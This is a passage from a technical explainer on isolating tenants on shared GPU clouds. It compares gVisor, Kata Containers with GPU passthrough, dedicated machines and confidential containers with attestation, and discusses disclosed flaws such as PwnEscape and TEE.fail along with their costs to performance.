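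Kubernetes tools normally find a node's GPUs by querying that driver. With passthrough, they find none, even though the GPUs are in the machine. Clipp instead scanned the PCI bus, the connection through which the host detects its hardware, and generated CDI descriptions of the GPUs it found. Providers may no longer have to write this software themselves, because NVIDIA's GPU Operator can attach GPUs to `vfio-pci` and report them to Kubernetes. Kata's guide uses version 26.3.0 or later of the Operator.

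Monitoring remains harder because NVIDIA's driver is inside the customer's virtual machine, where programs on the host can't query it about memory errors or unusual GPU use. The provider can run a monitoring program inside the virtual machine, but an attacker who controls the guest kernel can falsify its reports.

Servers with eight GPUs also have NVLink, a fast connection for exchanging data between GPUs without going through the main processor. If the hospital rents four of the GPUs and the law firm the other four, the provider has to divide NVLink between them too. Clipp ran Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's program for configuring the NVLink switches, in a separate, trusted virtual machine. Neither customer can change the division, but both depend on that virtual machine. Clipp also found that the GPUs are wired differently in Supermicro's servers than in NVIDIA's own, so software written for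 one may need changes for the other.

At first, virtual machines with eight GPUs took more than 30 minutes to start. Clipp reduced this to minutes with newer kernels, a newer Linux interface for managing the IOMMU, and "cold plugging" (attaching the GPUs before the virtual machine boots). For NVIDIA GPUs, Kata's developers now support only cold plugging. Even a few minutes can be too long if traffic rises suddenly, so a provider may have to keep some idle virtual machines running.

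Downloading the image can add to the delay. In the set-up Kata's developers describe, the virtual machine downloads the image itself. The kubelet normally gives up on a request after two minutes, so the developers recommend a longer limit. Their configuration for NVIDIA GPUs allows 20 minutes to create a container.

Clipp thinks this kind of service is best for running finished models. Customers who run them want to hand over an image without managing servers or signing a multimillion-dollar contract for a whole cluster.

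### Which earlier flaws would these designs have stopped?

| Flaw | gVisor | Kata Containers with GPU passthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Should stop it, because the sentry handles the container's calls | Limits it to the pod's own kernel and page cache |
| Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit | Probably not, because the toolkit still runs on the host | Limits them to the virtual machine |
| Flaws in the kernel-mode GPU driver | Only those in commands that gVisor blocks | Limits them to the virtual machine |
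| GPU Rowhammer | No | Should protect other tenants, but the researchers did not test it |
| Leaks between customers of one model server | No | No |
| Excessive permissions in the cluster | No | No |

E2B, which sells sandboxes for running untrusted code, says Copy Fail did not affect it because it uses virtual machines. Its guest kernels also omit the encryption interface that Copy Fail used. A provider can remove more features from a guest kernel than from a host kernel because the guest kernel has to support only one pod. E2B has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its explanation matches how the flaw worked.

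The toolkit flaws show why it matters where software runs. gVisor can work with NVIDIA's usual container runtime, which prepares the GPU files on the host before handing the container over to gVisor. An attack during preparation would therefore happen before gVisor's protections apply. In Kata's design, the equivalent preparation happens inside the virtual machine. Similarly, testers who escaped from containers in the 2026 retest of the toolkit reached only the surrounding virtual machine.

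Passthrough should also block the route that the Rowhammer attacks took from the GPU to the host, because the GPU's false messages would reach the guest kernel instead of the host kernel. gVisor doesn't block this route, because the attack uses ordinary GPU calculations and the driver stays on the host.

Neither design would have protected Replicate's queue. Kata puts a boundary around the whole pod, and Replicate had placed its own container in the customer's pod, so the two containers would have shared a virtual machine. A virtual machine can also send requests to a cloud's metadata service or to another tenant's pod unless the provider blocks them. Clipp's service used network policies from Cilium, a Kubernetes network plugin, which identify pods by their role in the cluster instead of by network addresses that can change.

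### PwnEscape: a leak from inside a virtual machine

In October 2026, a newly disclosed vulnerability, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), allowed a guest to read the host's memory without any flaw in the hypervisor. It was demonstrated on a live service built to run hostile code.

The cloud company Vercel rents out sandboxes in which customers, including AI agents, can run untrusted programs. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM (a virtual machine with very few virtual devices) with a container inside. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Vercel relies on the microVM as the security boundary and assumes that an attacker may control everything inside it, including the guest kernel. In August 2026, the company announced prizes totalling $1 million for researchers who broke out of the sandbox. Yibelo reports in *PwnEscape* that he found a flaw within three days, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analysing the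 kernel's source code under human direction.

The flaw was in the host's code for handling network packets. Each packet carries a checksum, a number that helps the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can have the host calculate the checksum and tell it where in the packet to write the result. According to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), the host's kernel did not check whether this position fell inside the packet's header, which holds its length and addresses, so a malicious guest could make the kernel overwrite a header it had already read. The kernel might then treat a 20-byte header as 60 bytes long and copy some of its own memory into the outgoing packet.

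As with CVE-2024-0132 in NVIDIA's toolkit, privileged software relied on something an attacker could change after the software checked it. The vulnerable code dated from changes made in 2008 and 2010.

Yibelo demonstrated three effects, but only one of them on Vercel's systems:

| Effect | Where Yibelo demonstrated it |
|---|---|
| Reading the host's memory | Vercel's live sandboxes |
| Crashing the host and every virtual machine on it | Yibelo's own machines |
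| Running code as root on the host | Yibelo's own machines |

Each packet could carry about 32 bytes of host memory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). That is the size of a common type of encryption key, and the guest could repeat the process with every packet it sent. Vercel said no report in the challenge showed anyone reading customers' files, secrets or application data. When the flaw became public, there was no sign that attackers had used it.

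Yibelo at first withheld the details of how the flaw led to control of the host. In November, Yibelo published *Firecracker VM Escape*, an account of running code as root on the host of a Firecracker test system. This was still a laboratory result, but publishing it made unpatched hosts easier to attack.

The Linux developers merged a fix on 14 October, one day before the disclosure. It makes the kernel check, at five points in its network code, that the checksum position is not inside the header. The developer who wrote it called it "a defence in depth measure" and distinguished it from a fuller check when packets enter the kernel. AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for testing on 16 October, so at least some operators were exposed after the flaw became public. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) notes that the kernel's developers rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and Red Hat at 8.8, while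 Ubuntu listed it as medium.

### Is a virtual machine still worth the cost?

PwnEscape followed several flaws in KVM, the part of Linux that acts as a hypervisor. Lukoshko (2026), in *Januscape and Bad Epoll*, describes Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), which had been in KVM for about 16 years and let a guest run commands as root on hosts with Intel or AMD processors. The same researcher had earlier reported a similar escape on Arm processors. Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) followed in August. On Intel hosts, it required a particular configuration for running virtual machines inside other virtual machines, according to Zaidi (2026), in *Mitigating Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) on Rocky Linux 8, 9, 10, and LTS Variants*.

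These flaws weaken the claim that a tenant in a virtual machine cannot reach the host, but they don't show that containers are just as safe. A process in a container can call large parts of the host's kernel directly, whereas a guest has to go through the hypervisor, its virtual devices and the host code behind them. Attackers were using Copy Fail within days of its disclosure. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks with Januscape, although a demonstration program was public. The breach at NHN Cloud did reach hypervisors, but by an unknown route.

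Counting flaws is a poor way to compare the designs, because the count also depends on how many people are looking for them. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products on six properties, including how much of the host a guest can reach, past flaws and the speed of security updates. They concluded that no single property was enough to judge a product. AI tools helped find both Copy Fail and PwnEscape, so more such discoveries seem likely. But when Nanos and colleagues looked at the number of disclosed Linux kernel flaws in August 2026, they found no statistically significant rise.

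The advice to use virtual machines for customers' code therefore still holds, but a provider also has to patch the host's kernel as quickly as if it ran ordinary containers. This is expensive on GPU servers because restarting the host stops every virtual machine on it, and large ones can take minutes to start before they begin to load a model. Without spare servers to take over the work during an update, a provider will be tempted to postpone the restart.

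### Layers and the components they share

Engineers often recommend several boundaries so that one flaw is not enough. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in a container's boundary, and a 10% chance of finding one in a virtual machine's. If the two are independent, the chance of getting through both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a flaw in a component that lets the attacker bypass both boundaries. The total becomes

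0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3%.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a shared component can account for most of the remaining risk. In that case, improving either boundary would do little to reduce it.

In Vercel's sandboxes, that component was the host's network code. Customers' packets have to leave the virtual machine, so neither the container nor the microVM could keep them from the host. Vercel had good reason to enforce its network rules on the host, because customers could have turned off rules inside their own virtual machines, but the host then has to process packets that an attacker has written.

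gVisor and an ordinary container share a component too, the host's GPU driver. A provider can avoid this by running gVisor inside a virtual machine that has its own GPU. A driver flaw would then lead only to the guest kernel, and gVisor would make that kernel harder to take over through other system calls. This could also have made PwnEscape harder to use, because AlmaLinux describes the attacker as someone who already controls the guest. The provider would have to accept the costs of both designs, including gVisor's limited choice of drivers.

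### Dedicated machines

Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines safer than containers for separating tenants on shared hardware, but "still risky" when they are the only barrier. They point out that the leading AI companies rent clusters of whole physical machines, without the provider's virtual machines on them.

A dedicated machine has no other customer's container or virtual machine for an attacker to reach. Copy Fail, a driver flaw or PwnEscape would expose only the customer's own data on that machine. It is also the most expensive choice for a small customer. If the hospital needs one GPU for an hour a day but has to rent a server with eight, it uses

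1/8 × 1/24 ≈ 0.5%

of the available GPU time. A hospital with many models, or one that runs its models all day, would waste much less.

Customers of dedicated machines still share hardware over time, because the provider later rents the same machine to someone else. Reinstalling the operating system replaces what is on the disk, but some components store their own software. For example, the BlueField network card's default mode lets a customer with root on the host replace the card's software. If an attacker in the law firm's account did this before the hospital rented the machine, the card could later interfere with the hospital's network traffic. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to block this access and to reinstall the card's operating system and firmware (the software that controls the hardware) before each new customer.

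Each server also has a management controller, which lets the provider restart or reinstall it remotely. At some providers, Nanos and colleagues could see information about other tenants because the network for these controllers was open. At another, a single provider key gave root access to every machine in the cluster, so someone who stole it could have entered them all, even if each customer had separate hardware.

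A virtual machine can be useful even on a server with one customer. The customer can be root in the guest without being the host's administrator, so an attacker with that access can't reach the network card or management controller without also escaping to the host. With GPU passthrough, the customer still controls the GPU directly, and the provider has to reset it before renting it out again. This arrangement needs as much hardware as a dedicated machine and adds the work of running virtual machines, but it protects the next customer as well as the current one.

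## Confidential containers: protecting a model from the machine's operator

Ordinary containers, gVisor and virtual machines protect the host from the code they run, but none of them stops someone with root access to the host from reading the hospital's prompts or the model's weights in memory.

Suppose a company licenses its medical model to a hospital, which runs it on a provider's machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the mistrust among the three parties. The model company fears that the provider will copy its weights, and the hospital fears that either of the others will read its patient notes. The provider can't be sure that the model company's software is harmless. An ordinary virtual machine helps only with the provider's concern.

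Encrypting the disk and the network doesn't close this gap, because the data is still readable in memory. Some methods calculate directly with encrypted data, but they can use up to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary calculation, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). Confidential computing instead uses hardware that lets the model server read the data but keeps out everyone else on the machine, including root.

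### Encrypted memory and a confidential GPU

Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run confidential virtual machines, using features called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the host never has and detects attempts to change that memory, as Asad and Grunseid explain for TDX in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The host can still start and stop the virtual machine, but an administrator who copies its memory gets only encrypted data.

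A model server also keeps weights and prompts in GPU memory, so the GPU needs protection. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver inside the virtual machine encrypts data before placing it in memory that the host can read. The GPU reads the data from there and decrypts it. Commands to the GPU also travel over an encrypted channel.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs also exchange data over NVLink. B200 GPUs encrypt this traffic. For servers with eight H100s or H200s, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed and gives all eight GPUs to one virtual machine.

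The open-source project Confidential Containers lets Kubernetes pods use this hardware. It uses Kata Containers, but makes each pod's virtual machine confidential. The project treats the hypervisor, other pods and the Kubernetes control plane as untrusted, according to its *Design Overview*.

### From encrypted weights to a running server

Encrypted memory protects little if the provider can start different software in the virtual machine, or pass off an ordinary virtual machine as a confidential one. The model company therefore requires proof, called attestation, before it hands over the key to its weights. The hardware reports what it has started and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

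NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the whole process. For the medical model, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The model company signs its container image, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions under which a server called the key broker may release the key.
2. Kubernetes picks a suitable node, and Kata Containers starts a confidential virtual machine with the GPU attached. The processor computes a hash of the machine's memory at start-up.
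3. A program in the virtual machine asks for the key. The verifier, which works with the key broker, replies with a random number.
4. The program collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, for example, or a GPU in the wrong mode.
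6. The key broker sends the key over an encrypted channel. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model server loads them and begins to accept requests.

The provider shouldn't control the key broker, because whoever controls it can approve any software. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service as a threat the design does not cover. The model company also has to trust the hardware manufacturers. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, the project's verifier, Trustee, uses an online service run by NVIDIA to check the GPU's report.

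### What the report covers

| Component | Does attestation cover it? |
|---|---|
| Kernel and system software in the virtual machine | Yes |
| NVIDIA driver | Yes, as part of that system software |
| GPU firmware and confidential mode | Yes, in the GPU's own report |
| Container image | Indirectly, through a policy that lists its digest |
| Weights stored in the image | Yes, through the same digest |
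| Weights on an attached volume | Not by default |

The driver is on this list because it runs inside the virtual machine, as it does in other Kata pods with a GPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the digest of the virtual machine's system image before the broker releases any production keys.

The container image is harder to cover, because the virtual machine downloads it after the processor has taken its measurement. Confidential Containers solves this with a policy, which Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes. The policy lists the digests of the permitted images and is part of a configuration document whose hash goes into the processor's signed report. The report therefore leads to the image's contents in steps:

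signed report → hash of the configuration → policy → image digest → image layers.

If the provider tries to start another image, a program inside the virtual machine refuses to run it. If the provider edits the policy to allow that image, the hash in the report changes and the key broker withholds the key. The policy can also block the command Kubernetes administrators normally use to open a shell in a pod.

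Kubernetes may change a pod description after the customer submits it, for instance by adding environment variables, which rules out the simpler approach of using a single hash of the whole description. Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, explains that the policy instead fixes some settings and lets others vary. This leaves gaps, and Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, the documentation of a product built on the same method, warns that the host can leave out environment variables or entire containers without breaking the policy. A model company should therefore not rely on an environment variable alone to turn on a security setting.

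The product also does not check the contents of attached volumes, including any weights stored there. Encryption keeps the weights secret, but some encryption methods don't detect changes to the file. The model company can make changes detectable with a signed manifest of hashes, if a program inside the virtual machine checks the signature and hashes. Open weights such as Llama's need this check too, even though they don't need to be secret.

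The measurements mostly describe the virtual machine at start-up. Kulke mentions language model servers as an example of very long-running programs, for which detecting later changes would require continuous measurement, which not all hardware supports.

### Production support in late 2026

NVIDIA released the first generally available version of its design for confidential containers in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. Experiments are free, but a company needs a licence from NVIDIA to use the GPU features in production. The design supports these GPUs:

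| GPU | One GPU in a virtual machine | Several GPUs in a virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Yes | Yes, in Protected PCIe mode |
| B200 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000 BSE | Yes | No |

A confidential container can use several GPUs only if its virtual machine takes all the GPUs in the server. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB and fit on two H100s with 80 GB each, but the customer would have to rent all eight GPUs. The same model fits on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, with 43 GB left for caches.

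NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* applies the condition to virtual machines with one GPU as well as those with several, while the NVIDIA release notes apply it only to those with several. The release notes are probably right, but a provider should check before planning to put the hospital and the law firm on the same server. Either way, every GPU in the server has to be in confidential mode, and the provider can't divide a GPU with MIG or NVIDIA's virtual GPU software.

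Red Hat supports confidential containers in production on physical servers, but offers them with NVIDIA GPUs only as a technology preview. Some companies already use NVIDIA's confidential mode to put their models on other people's machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, which use this mode on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights.

### How much speed it costs

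In tests by Chrapek and colleagues, Llama 2 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput on H100 GPUs in confidential mode. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend for Llama 3.1 8B on the newer H200.

Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 on Intel processors without a GPU, with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens. They measured throughput with batches of six requests and latency with single requests. TDX had an overhead of 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the machine, and 3.0% to 7.0% compared with an ordinary virtual machine, so part of the overhead came from virtualisation. When they spread the model over two processors, the overhead rose to between 12% and 24%.

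Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested a server with eight B200 GPUs in June 2026. They ran each test with confidential computing on and off, using the same machine and disks. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight when it generated long answers. The loss was greater on eight because the GPUs exchanged more encrypted data. Four GPUs reached 94% of the throughput of eight, so a customer with a whole server would do better to run two copies of the model, each on four GPUs.

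Other settings made confidential mode far slower. On one GPU, the standard version of SGLang lost 35% to 39% with some features turned off. Each time the server sends the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitated a model answering eight requests at once and sent about 181 such commands for each step:

| How the program sent its commands | Time per step, confidential mode off | Time per step, confidential mode on |
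|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.64 milliseconds | 6.36 milliseconds |
| Combined into one | 2.50 milliseconds | 2.59 milliseconds |

Model servers can combine commands in the same way with CUDA graphs. Together with several fixes to SGLang, CUDA graphs cut the performance loss on one GPU to below 1%. Larger batches also help, because more requests share the fixed overhead of each command.

The hospital might lose more than these best figures suggest. Long patient notes with short answers make the server spend most of its time processing prompts, and on several GPUs this is when encrypted traffic between them causes the most delay. Loading a model also takes longer. Encrypted transfers to a GPU ran at about 10 GB per second, so 140 GB of weights would take at least

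140 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 14 seconds.

This matters most to a provider that often swaps models on the same GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues, who found that swapping was slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took.

### TEE.fail

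In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing that requires physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device called an interposer between the processor and its DDR5 memory and records the data passing between them. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

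The recorded data is encrypted, but SC Media reports that the attack exploited the deterministic encryption that Intel and AMD use for memory. If *E* is the encryption function, *k* the key, *a* the memory address and *m* the data, the interposer sees

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *m*).

Whenever a program writes the same data to the same address, *c* is the same. An attacker who knows how a program works can use these repetitions to learn about the values it handles, including secret keys.

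The researchers extracted keys from virtual machines protected by TDX and SEV-SNP, breaking the guarantee that the machine's owner cannot read a guest's secrets. In some cases, they also obtained attestation signing keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report describing a protected virtual machine that does not exist. A key broker that accepts the report would send the attacker the key that decrypts the model's weights. NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the processor's attestation of the virtual machine that controls the GPU, so the researchers could also run AI programs without any protection while passing attestation.

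AMD replied that it did not plan a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel does not plan one either, according to SC Media. NVIDIA also treats most physical attacks as out of scope and tells operators to keep the machines in secure data centres.

This position is reasonable for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company. Most of the company's administrators work remotely and never touch the servers, and an intruder who breaks in over the network can't install an interposer. The position is much weaker for a model company that sends its weights to a customer's own data centre, which NVIDIA promotes as a main use of confidential containers, because the people who might copy the weights also control physical access to the servers. The model company could reduce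 the risk by releasing keys only to processors it has registered, so that a signing key stolen from some other machine would be useless, but it would still have to trust the staff at each site.

### What the operator and attackers can still do

Attestation shows that the virtual machine started with approved software, which may still have flaws. If the model company had approved a version of vLLM with the video flaw CVE-2026-22778, an attacker could have taken over the server inside the confidential virtual machine and read every prompt, and attestation would still have succeeded. After fixing such a flaw, the model company has to approve the new image and remove the old one from the approved list. If the old image stays on the list, the provider could restart it and still get the key. Confidential computing also doesn't separate customers who share one model server.

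The hospital's prompts are also at risk from the model company, whose software handles them and could record them or send them elsewhere. The protection that shuts out the provider also makes it hard for anyone to watch what the software does. NVIDIA recommends that the parties agree on logging rules and permitted network connections, and consider source code reviews or outside audits for sensitive data. Network policies can limit where the software sends data, but the hospital depends on the provider to enforce them.

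Prompts also need protection on their way to the virtual machine. If the provider's gateway decrypts requests before forwarding them, the provider can read them. The hospital should therefore encrypt its requests so that only the attested virtual machine can decrypt them.

The provider can still delete the pod, cut off its network or refuse to start it. Confidential computing does not protect availability, so a hospital that depends on the model needs a second copy elsewhere, preferably with another provider.

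Encryption doesn't hide traffic patterns either. The provider can see when the hospital sends requests and the rough length of each one. If the server sends each token as soon as the model generates it, the provider may also be able to estimate the length of the answers. Other tenants may learn something through hardware they share with the hospital, such as the processor's caches. Zvonko Kaiser, an engineer at NVIDIA, points out that a tenant's attestation report does not cover how the operator shares the hardware and control plane among tenants.
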